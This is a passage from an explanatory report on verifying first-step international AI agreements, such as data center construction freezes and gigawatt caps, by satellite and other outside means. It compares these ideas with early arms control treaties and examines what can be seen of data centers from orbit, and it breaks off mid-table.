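# First-step AI agreements verified only from outside: construction freezes, gigawatt caps and national technical means

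## What does it mean to verify an AI agreement by national technical means alone?

National technical means are the tools one state uses to check on another without its permission, such as reconnaissance satellites, radar and listening stations. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on these tools alone, without inspectors, to verify the first limits they placed on their nuclear forces in 1972. Under some proposals for limiting artificial intelligence, governments would similarly start with a rule coarse enough to check from orbit, such as a freeze on new large data centers or a cap on the electrical capacity of a single site. They would leave on-site inspection, by people or instruments that the inspected state lets in, for a later round. Such a deal is called a first-step agreement, meaning an early, limited and lightly verified agreement that is meant to lead to a stronger one.

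### Data centers, chips and power

Developers train a large AI model by running an enormous number of calculations that adjust its internal values to improve its outputs. Running the finished model for millions of users also takes a great deal of calculation. Both use specialised chips, mostly Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and rivals such as Google's TPUs. The biggest training runs need many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so companies put them close together.

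A data center is a site that houses AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites through satellite images, permits and company documents, counts a group of buildings as one AI data center if they share an owner or operator, run AI hardware and are close together, which as a rule of thumb means less than 10 km apart. The main halls hold racks of servers, which contain the chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the equipment around the halls, which includes substations that bring in grid power, sometimes gas turbines, rows of backup generators, and chillers or cooling towers that carry heat away. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so a site with a lot of computing needs a lot of cooling equipment, much of which sits outdoors.

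Discussions of limits often use two units, the FLOP and the H100-equivalent. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a cluster of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) defines an H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. The figures in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) work out to about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second for each H100-equivalent.

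A smaller site can do the same training run as a larger one if its owner is willing to wait. The most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10^25 FLOP to train, according to Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, running at its peak of 2 × 10^19 operations per second, would finish that in 500,000 seconds, or a little under six days. A million H100-equivalents would need less than an hour and a half. Real runs fall well short of peak speed, so both would take longer, but the ratio between the two times would hold.

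Outside observers can estimate how many chips a site holds from visible signs of its power supply. An H100 needs roughly 1 kW, including its share of the server around it, so *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts (MW). At that rate, a gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) runs about a million. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) allows slightly more power, about 6 MW for 5,000 chips, or 1.2 kW per chip.

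At the end of November 2026 the largest operating site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI. Epoch AI put its IT power at 1,246 MW, up from an estimate of 946 MW early that month. For comparison, the leading data centers of mid-2024 had only about 100,000 H100-equivalents each. These are the five largest sites by power in Epoch AI's data, with the last column worked out from the two before it:

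| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

Newer chips generally fit more computing into each megawatt, which is why Colossus 2, with its Nvidia B200 and B300 chips, has more computing per megawatt than the H100 rule of thumb implies. New Carlisle draws more power than Abilene but has a fifth less computing capacity. A cap on megawatts therefore limits computing only roughly, and the same cap allows more computing as chips improve.

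A power cap also has to specify which power it limits. IT power covers only the computing hardware, while total facility power adds cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) usually estimates the total by multiplying IT power by 1.2 or 1.4, so a 1 GW cap on the whole facility would leave about 710 to 830 MW for computers. IT power and total facility power here both refer to capacity. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, because machines stand idle or need maintenance.

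### Monitoring and judgment

*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, defines verification as the process by which one country assesses whether another is complying with an agreement. This process draws on the treaty text, which sets out what the parties may do, and on monitoring systems, which gather data on what they are doing. Analysts then sort the data and compare sources, and political leaders decide whether the other country is complying. If they decide it is not, they must choose a response, which can range from a private question to leaving the treaty.

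Even with good monitoring, someone has to judge whether a party has complied. For Colossus 2 in June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the generating equipment about 900 MW. Its published estimate, which also drew on a company filing, was 946 MW. If a treaty had capped the site at 900 MW, one figure would have been under the cap, one at it and one over it. The monitoring would have been very good by the standards of arms control, but someone would still have had to decide whether to accuse the other side of cheating.

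No outside body decided whether Washington and Moscow were complying with their nuclear treaties. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, describe how each state analysed the evidence for itself and took its concerns to a joint commission. They call compliance assessments "almost always a matter of judgment", sometimes made on political grounds. An AI agreement without inspectors would work in much the same way, and a government would also have trouble persuading others of its findings. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that third countries may not believe satellite images, which can be ambiguous, or documents from an intelligence agency, which might be forgeries.

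The American standard for adequate verification has been confidence in detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. Wasil and colleagues apply this idea to AI as "early and reliable" warning, meaning that detection should be very likely and should come before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. Adequate verification can miss small violations, provided that their effects stay small. No measurement can determine exactly which violations are small enough to tolerate. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that technical evidence narrows the range of defensible answers and that politicians then choose how much of the remaining risk to accept. For AI, they would have to choose without much agreement on how large a lead a given amount of extra computing would provide.

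### Three classes of method

Wasil and colleagues consider two violations, unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs, and sort ten ways of detecting them by whose cooperation each one needs.

Their first class, national technical means, covers methods they say a nation can use unilaterally: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The second class depends on inspectors having access to data centers, chip factories and AI developers, where they might check chip serial numbers against a declared inventory, count the machines that print circuits onto silicon, or review code and interview staff. The third class depends on hardware, with chips that would report their location or send an alert when used in a forbidden way. The countries that make advanced chips would have to agree on new designs, which would still leave the problem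 of the millions of chips already in use.

The classes depend on one another. Wasil and colleagues think data center inspections could probably detect an unauthorized training run only if the chips kept a log of their activity. Without those logs, an inspector could count the chips but would struggle to establish how they were used last month.

The unilateral class is broader than the term "national technical means" usually allows, and several of its methods need more help than the label suggests:

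| Method | What a state can do alone | What it cannot get alone |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Photograph sites from orbit, in visible light and infrared | Closer views from aircraft or drones, which need access to airspace |
| Energy monitoring | Infer supply from visible turbines and substations; obtain grid data by espionage | Utility records, or meters on the grid |
| Whistleblowers | Offer money and a secure channel from abroad | Legal protection and job security for people inside the watched state |
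| Customs data | Read its own export records and those its allies share | Records of chips that the watched state makes and uses at home |
| Financial intelligence | Watch payments that pass through banks under its own law | Payments between domestic firms through domestic banks |

Satellite imagery is the only method that needs nothing from anybody on the ground. Signals intelligence and espionage also need no permission, but how much they reveal is hard to judge from public information. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly class satellites as unilateral, aerial surveillance as dependent on airspace access, and power monitoring as dependent on utilities. Baker uses the narrower definition from nuclear arms control, in which national technical means are state-owned technologies for remote observation, and he lists human sources and the monitoring of purchases separately.

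The value of customs data for unilateral verification depends on where a country gets its AI chips. If it imports nearly all of them, the exporters' records could be among the best evidence available, and they can be read without that country's consent. If it has its own chip industry, those records cover only part of the supply and can be close to useless for verifying an agreement.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) ranks outside observation lower than some other schemes do. It sets out six layers of verification and places satellite images outside all six, among the "less robust" supplements. One of the six layers is national intelligence, which the paper says may be feasible unilaterally, though its effectiveness is unclear. The low ranking of satellites makes sense because the paper is mainly concerned with checking which models, data and code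 a developer used, for example whether a model passed a safety test before its release, and satellite images can't show that. Satellites are more useful for one of the paper's narrower goals, confirming that nobody has a hidden AI data center, and most useful when an agreement concerns the buildings themselves.

### The case for starting outside, and the objection to it

The strategy is to agree now on rules about the buildings, which each side can already check for itself, and to add inspection later. Albert Wenger, who writes the blog Continuations, made the case briefly in 2026 in *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, which calls for a "coarse but verifiable" agreement between the United States and China on how many gigawatts of data centers each may add. He argues that the next stage of the race, in which AI systems improve themselves, depends on huge additions of capacity, so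 even a crude limit would cause significant delay. Besides satellite monitoring, he wants an accounting system for chips and an inspection body, but a government could begin to check his initial limit without either.

One reason for that order is that the satellites already exist, and governments would fly them with or without a treaty. Inspections could also expose secrets that satellites mostly would not, because the same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Daley warns that an inspector checking one training run could learn how quickly the host can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks lie. The more advanced technical methods are not ready. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that states could circumvent monitoring built into chips, or attached to them, until research makes substantial progress.

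Construction is also slow enough to give warning. Among the American sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, it took between one and 3.6 years to get from the start of building to 1 GW of facility power, including projections for unfinished sites. A government that spotted the groundwork for a forbidden site would have months to object before the chips were running. A training run would be harder to catch in time because it might be over in weeks.

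Baker recommends building an initial, incomplete verification system whose gaps states can close quickly once they have the political will. He observes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. This supports starting with light verification, but Baker wants the early system to come with legal authorities and methods that can expand. A bare understanding that each side will watch the other by satellite creates neither, so the negotiators would have to write the path to inspection into the agreement or hope to find it later.

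The central objection to verifying an agreement only from outside is that what can be seen may not be what matters. A satellite image can show that a site exists and roughly how much power it could use, but not whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training a model that the agreement was meant to prevent. Daley calls training compute a warning indicator, distinct from capability itself, since better methods can produce more capable models on the same hardware.

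A ban on building new sites removes the need to verify what they would be used for, but it doesn't cover the gigawatts of data centers already running. It also works only if dangerous development needs sites big enough to notice. Scher and Thiergart doubt that it does, because they expect that developers could spread one training run over many separate clusters of around 5,000 chips, each drawing about 6 MW. They would therefore rather track the chips than the data centers.

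## How did early arms agreements work without inspectors?

Governments limited battleships in 1922, nuclear tests in 1963, and missile launchers and missile defences in 1972 without sending inspectors. Negotiators chose limits that rivals could check from a distance and left out much of what they couldn't. The parties mostly kept to these limits, with one large exception in Siberia, but put more effort into whatever the limits didn't cover.

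### The Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. With a few exceptions, they also agreed not to start building any capital ships for ten years from 12 November 1921, the day their conference opened.

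The treaty has no article on inspection. Each government instead had to tell the others when it authorised a replacement ship, laid the keel and finished the work, and to report the ship's weight and main dimensions. Breaking the ten-year halt in secret would have been difficult because a battleship under construction spends years in a shipyard. Tonnage was harder to check. The treaty counted "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water. A foreign naval attaché could judge a ship's length from the quayside but would largely have had to take its weight on trust. A freeze on new data centers would similarly be easier to check than a cap on their power, because an observer can recognise a building site but has to estimate its megawatts.

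In 1930 the same powers signed a second treaty in London, the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, which extended the halt to the end of 1936. Meanwhile, the powers built other kinds of ship. A U.S. Navy history notes that they had used most of their battleship allowances but little of their aircraft carrier allowances. The 1922 treaty let each country convert two capital-ship hulls into carriers. It set no total for warships of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches, and the navies competed in cruisers of about that size. Japan gave the required two years' notice of termination in December 1934, and the tonnage limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

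### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

A nuclear explosion in the open air spreads radioactive debris across borders, where other countries can collect it. An underground explosion mostly shows up as a tremor, which can look like an earthquake. In 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out what a monitoring network could detect. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the air as small as one kiloton, but only nine in ten underground explosions of five kilotons or more (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). They left it unclear who would staff the posts and how to decide whether a suspicious tremor needed a site visit.

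The United States wanted a ban on all nuclear tests, with a yearly quota of visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. In the early 1960s it usually asked for 20 visits, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory. It later treated 8 to 10 as sufficient to deter cheating, and President Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. The Soviet Union usually offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and returned to two or three at the end of 1962. By early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. He stresses that each government based its number on how much doubt it would tolerate, not on seismology.

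The gap looks small, but the two governments also disagreed about what inspectors were for. Burr and Montford write that officials in Washington were convinced inspection would help open up Soviet society. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, suspected as much and complained that the Western scientists wanted to bring in spies. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." New American data also suggested that the Geneva experts had badly understated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes. That turned out to be wrong, but it hardened the American position during the talks.

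On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and stopped insisting on a complete test ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The negotiators could then leave out underground tests, which "eliminated the need for the on-site inspections" that worried Moscow, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. After years of deadlock, they agreed in 12 days to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. Underground tests remained legal as long as the debris stayed inside the testing country's borders, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* explains. Other countries could check this by sampling the air outside those borders.

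Both superpowers then moved their testing underground. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's table *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006* makes it possible to count the tests before and after the treaty:

| | Tests of all kinds, to the end of 1963 | Atmospheric tests, 1964 onward | Underground tests, 1964 onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 349 | 0 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 0 | 494 |

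The United States and the Soviet Union carried out about twice as many nuclear tests after the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty as before it. The Soviet Union had conducted only two underground tests before the treaty, so the treaty moved its testing to a method it had barely used. France and China, which didn't sign, together exploded another 69 devices in the atmosphere.

The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the countries that had done most of it, which Burr and Montford call a significant public health success. They cite a US government study which tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. But the treaty did little to slow weapons development, and they think it even helped that development by making underground tests "a routine event."

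Verification was only part of the reason for the gap. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff also wanted to keep testing, and they supported the treaty on condition that the White House continued the test programme and improved America's own monitoring. A government that wants to keep an activity has a reason to call it unverifiable. Negotiators of an AI agreement might likewise leave out small or military data centers, either because satellites would miss them or because somebody wanted to keep them.

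### SALT I and the freeze on missile silos

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I, ran from November 1969 to May 1972. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reproduces a State Department account, describes intensive research into how to verify an agreement without access to the other side's territory. The Soviet Union was then adding about 200 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) a year. The United States had not added any since 1967 but was fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to carry several warheads and send each to a separate target.

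The closest precedent for a moratorium on data center construction is the Interim Agreement on offensive weapons, one of two documents that President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Its first article, as printed in *SALT I*, commits the parties "not to start construction of additional fixed land-based" ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. Each side could finish the launchers it was already building. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, this froze the United States at 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union at 1,618. Separate ceilings covered missile submarines and their launch tubes.

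Fixed launchers were easy to count because each was a large hole in the ground that took heavy digging to make and then stayed in place. A launcher on a truck or train could move between photographs. The American delegation wanted to ban mobile land-based launchers but dropped the proposal to finish the agreement. It declared only that the United States would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

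The agreement was to last five years unless a fuller one replaced it sooner, and either party could leave with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The five-year limit made the unequal numbers easier to accept. In congressional testimony reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), a witness summarised the supporters' case that the agreement, whatever its defects, was a "worthwhile first step" towards others that would suit the United States better. The United States also warned that failure to reach a fuller agreement within five years could be grounds for leaving the treaty on missile defences, which both sides had signed the same day and which had no end date.

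#### The promise not to interfere

Both 1972 documents contain the same three paragraphs on verification, which are the source of the modern non-interference clause. The first requires each party to use the "national technical means of verification at its disposal" in keeping with international law. The second forbids each party to interfere with the other's means. The third forbids "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification. In effect, each government accepted that the other's satellites would photograph its missile fields, and promised not to attack or blind those satellites or hide its missiles from them.

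The ban on concealment did not require changes in existing construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could go on doing so. The word "deliberate" also left room for argument about motives. The Americans evidently saw the difficulty, because they put on record how important they considered the clause for submarines, both at berth and during fitting-out. An AI agreement that copied this wording would protect satellites' view of construction sites, but it would not require anyone to move chips or cooling equipment out from under a roof.

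Complaints went to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, where each side could raise ambiguous events and volunteer information. The commission had no inspectors and could not rule on disputes.

#### The argument over "heavy" missiles

Article II barred both countries from converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones. The Soviet Union had 308 SS-9 heavy missiles, while the United States had no modern equivalent. Heavy missiles worried American planners because each could carry many warheads powerful enough to destroy silos.

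The negotiators never agreed on what counted as a "heavy" ICBM. On the day of signing, the American delegation announced that it would count an ICBM as heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM then in service. The Soviet delegation did not accept this definition. Both sides did agree that silo dimensions could grow by no more than 10–15 percent.

That rule gave satellites something to measure, but it still let silos grow considerably. A silo that is 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper has 52 percent more volume (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). The Soviet Union replaced its light SS-11 missile with the SS-19, which it fitted into slightly enlarged SS-11 silos. The SS-19 was so much larger and more accurate that American officials regarded it as practically a new heavy missile.

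Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told the story in *Reflections: The SALT Process* (1979). American monitoring soon detected the new missiles, and the State Department presented the evidence to Moscow. Soviet officials did not dispute it but replied that nothing in the agreement prevented the change, and Moynihan conceded that nothing did. He found no conclusive proof that the Soviet Union had committed any major violation of the text, but it had ignored what the Americans had said they hoped for and had not secured in the agreement. Better satellites would not have helped, because the fault was in the drafting. A power cap would invite the same sort of dispute if it failed to define which buildings make up one site or which power counts.

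#### The warheads

Moynihan's larger complaint was that SALT I limited the wrong thing. A person could get hurt by falling into a silo, he wrote, but it was warheads that killed people, and the agreement put no limit on them. The tables compiled by Norris and Cochran, in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1989*, show what happened while it was in force, from October 1972 to October 1977, and in the following year:

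| End of year | 1972 | 1977 | 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US missile launchers | 1,710 | 1,710 | 1,710 |
| US missile warheads | 4,028 | 6,976 | 7,264 |
| US warheads including bombers | 7,873 | 10,810 | 11,031 |
| Soviet missile launchers | 2,050 | 2,405 | 2,400 |
| Soviet missile warheads | 2,005 | 3,674 | 4,948 |
| Soviet warheads including bombers | 2,573 | 4,242 | 5,516 |

The United States kept the same number of missile launchers and added nearly 3,000 warheads to them in five years. Soviet launchers increased largely because the agreement let Moscow finish those already under construction in 1972. Beyond that, Moscow could add submarine launchers only by retiring an equal number of older launchers. The Soviet Union had 1,547 ICBMs with one warhead each in 1972 and 1,398 ICBMs with a total of 4,186 warheads in 1979.

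These are estimates, and the Pentagon's published figures were lower. They had the American total rising from 5,700 in mid-1972 to 8,400 in September 1977, and the Soviet total from 2,500 to 3,300. Norris and Cochran think the public figures left out many bomber weapons. Both sets of figures rise, and in July 1979 William Perry, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate that each country had added about 3,000 warheads since 1972.

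A satellite cannot see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, but a rule on missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs) could have used some other outside evidence. Moynihan mentions that American ships watched Soviet test missiles come down in the Pacific and recorded the pattern in which multiple warheads landed. American leaders also had their own reasons for leaving MIRVs unrestricted. According to *Diverting the Arms Race*, a study of Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger, the two men were counting on MIRVs to restore American nuclear superiority and misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would build its own.

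Both governments were open about their intentions. Weeks after the signing, Nixon told reporters that Brezhnev had made it "absolutely clear" that Soviet programmes would go ahead wherever the agreement did not control them, and argued that America had to do the same. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes the extra ICBM warheads as central to the Soviet modernisation that followed, which helped prompt a large American build-up.

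Putting better chips in an existing data center is like putting MIRVs on an existing missile. A freeze on new data centers would stop construction, as SALT I did for new missile silos, but unless the agreement also covered equipment, companies could replace the chips in existing halls with newer ones that do more computing for the same power. Satellite images might show little change outside the buildings.

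### The ABM Treaty and the Krasnoyarsk radar

The second document of May 1972, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, limited each country to two missile defence sites with up to 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. The aim was to prevent either side from defending its whole territory, since that would have encouraged the other to build more missiles.

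Interceptors are small, and a country could make them in secret and deploy them quickly. But a nationwide defence would also need huge radars, which take years to build, so the negotiators treated radar construction as a sign that a country was preparing one. Article VI(b) allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory and facing outward. A radar in that position can warn of an attack but is badly placed to guide interceptors over the interior, and a satellite photograph can show where a radar stands and which way it faces.

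In July 1983 an American satellite found a large radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the Soviet Union and close to missile bases. *Soviet Radar Site*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that work had been going on for several years and that cloud and the long Arctic night had delayed the discovery. It said the structure was ten stories high and due to become operational in 1987. Satellites had missed a ten-story building in the open for years, but they still found it about four years before it was due to operate.

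The Soviet government answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The reply was clever because Article VI(b) restricts radars by purpose as well as by place, and a photograph cannot prove purpose. It was also untrue, and Soviet officials knew it. Katayev (1986), a Soviet arms control official, admitted in an internal note that the radar contradicted the article because its antenna faced inward. In public, the government made countercharges about American radars in Greenland and Britain.

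The evidence gradually became more public. In April 1987 the Los Angeles Times reported that Jane's Defence Weekly had printed a satellite image from a Swedish commercial firm that appeared to confirm the American charge (*The World*, 1987). Later that year Moscow let a group of US congressmen visit the site and film it. But nobody could force a settlement. Richard Perle, an assistant defense secretary, dismissed the Standing Consultative Commission as a forum for ambiguities, saying the problem was violations.

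Washington was also unsure what to do. In a July 1988 memo, *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, national security adviser Powell told President Reagan that his advisers were split over whether to declare a "material breach", which would have given the United States a legal basis for suspending the treaty. The experts agreed that the ban on such radars was essential because their slow construction gave warning, and most thought the work already done had eroded that warning. But no agency proposed suspending any part of the treaty, and some officials feared that declaring a breach and then doing nothing would look weak. Under the options paper attached to the memo, the United States would refuse any new treaty on strategic or space weapons until Moscow resolved the matter.

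That pressure, along with a new Soviet leadership, eventually worked. In the same month Moscow offered to dismantle the radar if Washington would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Mikhail Gorbachev dropped the conditions in September 1989, and on 23 October his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station was an open violation of the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) dates the first signs of demolition to May 1990, nearly seven years after the radar was discovered and more than six months after the Soviet admission.

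Outside monitoring did reasonably well by the standard of adequate verification. Satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar before it worked, and in 1985 the head of the US arms control agency said that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security. An AI agreement would leave far less time to detect and resolve violations. A gigawatt data center can take as little as a year to build, so one that stayed hidden as long as the radar did could be running before anyone objected, and a six-year dispute would outlast several generations of AI models.

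### Who has accepted these clauses

Non-interference clauses became a regular feature of agreements between Washington and Moscow, including the later INF and START treaties. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) examined a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre of 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 and 99 mechanisms for checking compliance. All 10 non-interference clauses and all 7 bans on concealment in the database are bilateral. When the bilateral treaties provide for inspectors, the parties nearly always inspect each other, while under the multilateral treaties an institution often does the inspecting.

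Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the non-interference clauses to the fact that the monitoring tools belong to individual states. Two rivals with comparable satellites both gain from promising not to interfere with each other's. A country with no satellites of its own gives up secrecy and gets little back unless someone shares the images with it. They conclude that a multilateral AI treaty protecting national technical means would be novel.

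The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed by 22 states, prohibits interfering with national technical means of verification, such as satellites, and concealing things from them. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty also prohibits interference. But both treaties provide for on-site inspections, so they are not precedents for relying on satellites alone. The Limited Test Ban Treaty is a better precedent because more than a hundred countries signed it without any inspectors, but it banned explosions that many of them could detect on their own. The closest precedent for a limit on data centers is still an agreement between two powers that could each monitor the other.

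## What can be learned about a data center from outside?

A data center looks much like a warehouse, so analysts identify it mainly by the power and cooling equipment around it. Soviet missile silos were easier for American analysts to recognise because few other structures look like them. Once analysts know where a data center is, they can use satellite images to date its construction accurately and make a fair estimate of its power capacity. The images are less reliable for finding unreported sites, and they reveal very little about what the chips are computing.

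### The visible equipment

The Federation of American Scientists focuses on "hyperscale" data centers, by which it means sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Identifying their equipment requires images with a resolution of 50 cm or better, meaning that each pixel covers a square of ground at most 50 cm wide. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, depending on the resolution, the place and the seller.

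| Feature | Appearance from above | Common difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | The largest building on the site, with a pale roof that is flat or nearly flat | Warehouses look similar, though they usually have only trucks and loading bays around them |
| Substation | A grey concrete lot with transformers, metal frames and cables | It may be indoors, as in parts of China and the Gulf, or may serve a neighbour |
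| Gas turbines | Round exhaust stacks beside square air intakes, in neat rows | Many sites get their power from a plant elsewhere |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow rectangles along the halls, without fans | Their total capacity may be well below the site's peak power |
| Cooling towers | Large blocks with round fans several feet across | Other cooling equipment can look similar |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with grids of small fans on top | The fans are clear only in images sharper than about 30 cm |

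None of these features is conclusive on its own. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation to distinguish AI data centers from warehouses and factories. Some sites lack part of that combination. For example, Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

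### Finding an unreported site

Epoch AI's researchers usually learn of a data center from a company announcement, a news report, a commercial database or social media, and then use satellite images to locate and study it. The New York Times, for example, first alerted them to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi. They knew that some were in Madison County, so they searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings on it from an Amazon site they had already studied in Indiana. They rarely discover a data center by searching images, but they have sometimes found one by chance. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in an Ohio business park, they came across data centers belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

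*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) also used images in a supporting role. Its researchers took addresses from commercial records and checked that each one fell on a building that could reasonably be a hyperscale data center. They caution that some facilities may not yet appear in the available images because companies are building so fast.

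The Federation doubts that analysts could find even hyperscale sites without knowing roughly where to look, because the buildings may look too generic. It considers automatic detection mostly a future possibility, since a program would need many training images and would still have to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings.

A 2025 classifier by Joshua Clymer gives some reason for more optimism. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data center above 10 MW in its test sample. It missed the only four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of these was a small university cluster.

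This is weak evidence for a precise detection threshold at 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many facilities above 10 MW were in the sample, so the perfect score could come from only a few sites. They acknowledge that their threshold depends on a single public analysis. That analysis is enough to show that detection is possible at 10 MW, but it doesn't establish the smallest detectable size. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research doesn't reflect. The result also depends on nobody deliberately hiding the facility.

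Even a method that reliably identifies known data centers could produce too many false alarms when searching a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low. If a program examined a million large buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have to separate perhaps a thousand real sites from 10,000 false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend using satellites as a first filter and confirming the results with other sources.

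So the Federation's pessimism and Clymer's perfect score are compatible. A program may recognise nearly every large data center it is shown and still be of limited use for searching a continent. Analysts would probably do better to search for construction, as Epoch AI's researchers did in Madison County, because they can compare images of the same land from different months and examine only the places that have changed.

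#### How much of the world Epoch AI has found

Epoch AI's hub roughly shows how much researchers can find using public sources and commercial images. In late 2025 it covered facilities with about 15% of the world's leading AI chips. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The hub now lists 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW.

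The missing half may not be hard to find, because Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. But Epoch AI also says that some sites are too obscure to appear in the news or in databases, and that the many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

Coverage of China is much thinner. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that reuses Epoch AI's data, counted only three Chinese sites among the 86 and attributes this to the limits of what open sources can verify. The count is low even though Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to balance its coverage. One reason for the gap is that researchers often have less paperwork to work from outside the United States. American local governments typically put building and air-quality permits online, and these can include blueprints, owners'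 names and the number and size of the backup generators.

Under an agreement between Washington and Beijing, China could learn a lot about American data centers from public documents, while the United States would depend more on its satellites and spies to learn about Chinese ones. American intelligence agencies presumably know of more than three Chinese sites, but outsiders cannot judge how many more.

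### Why smaller sites blend in

The 10 MW threshold has a physical explanation, which is that the kind of cooling equipment a data center needs changes with its size. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes of facility:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | Mostly on much larger buildings |
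| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or on a concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices |
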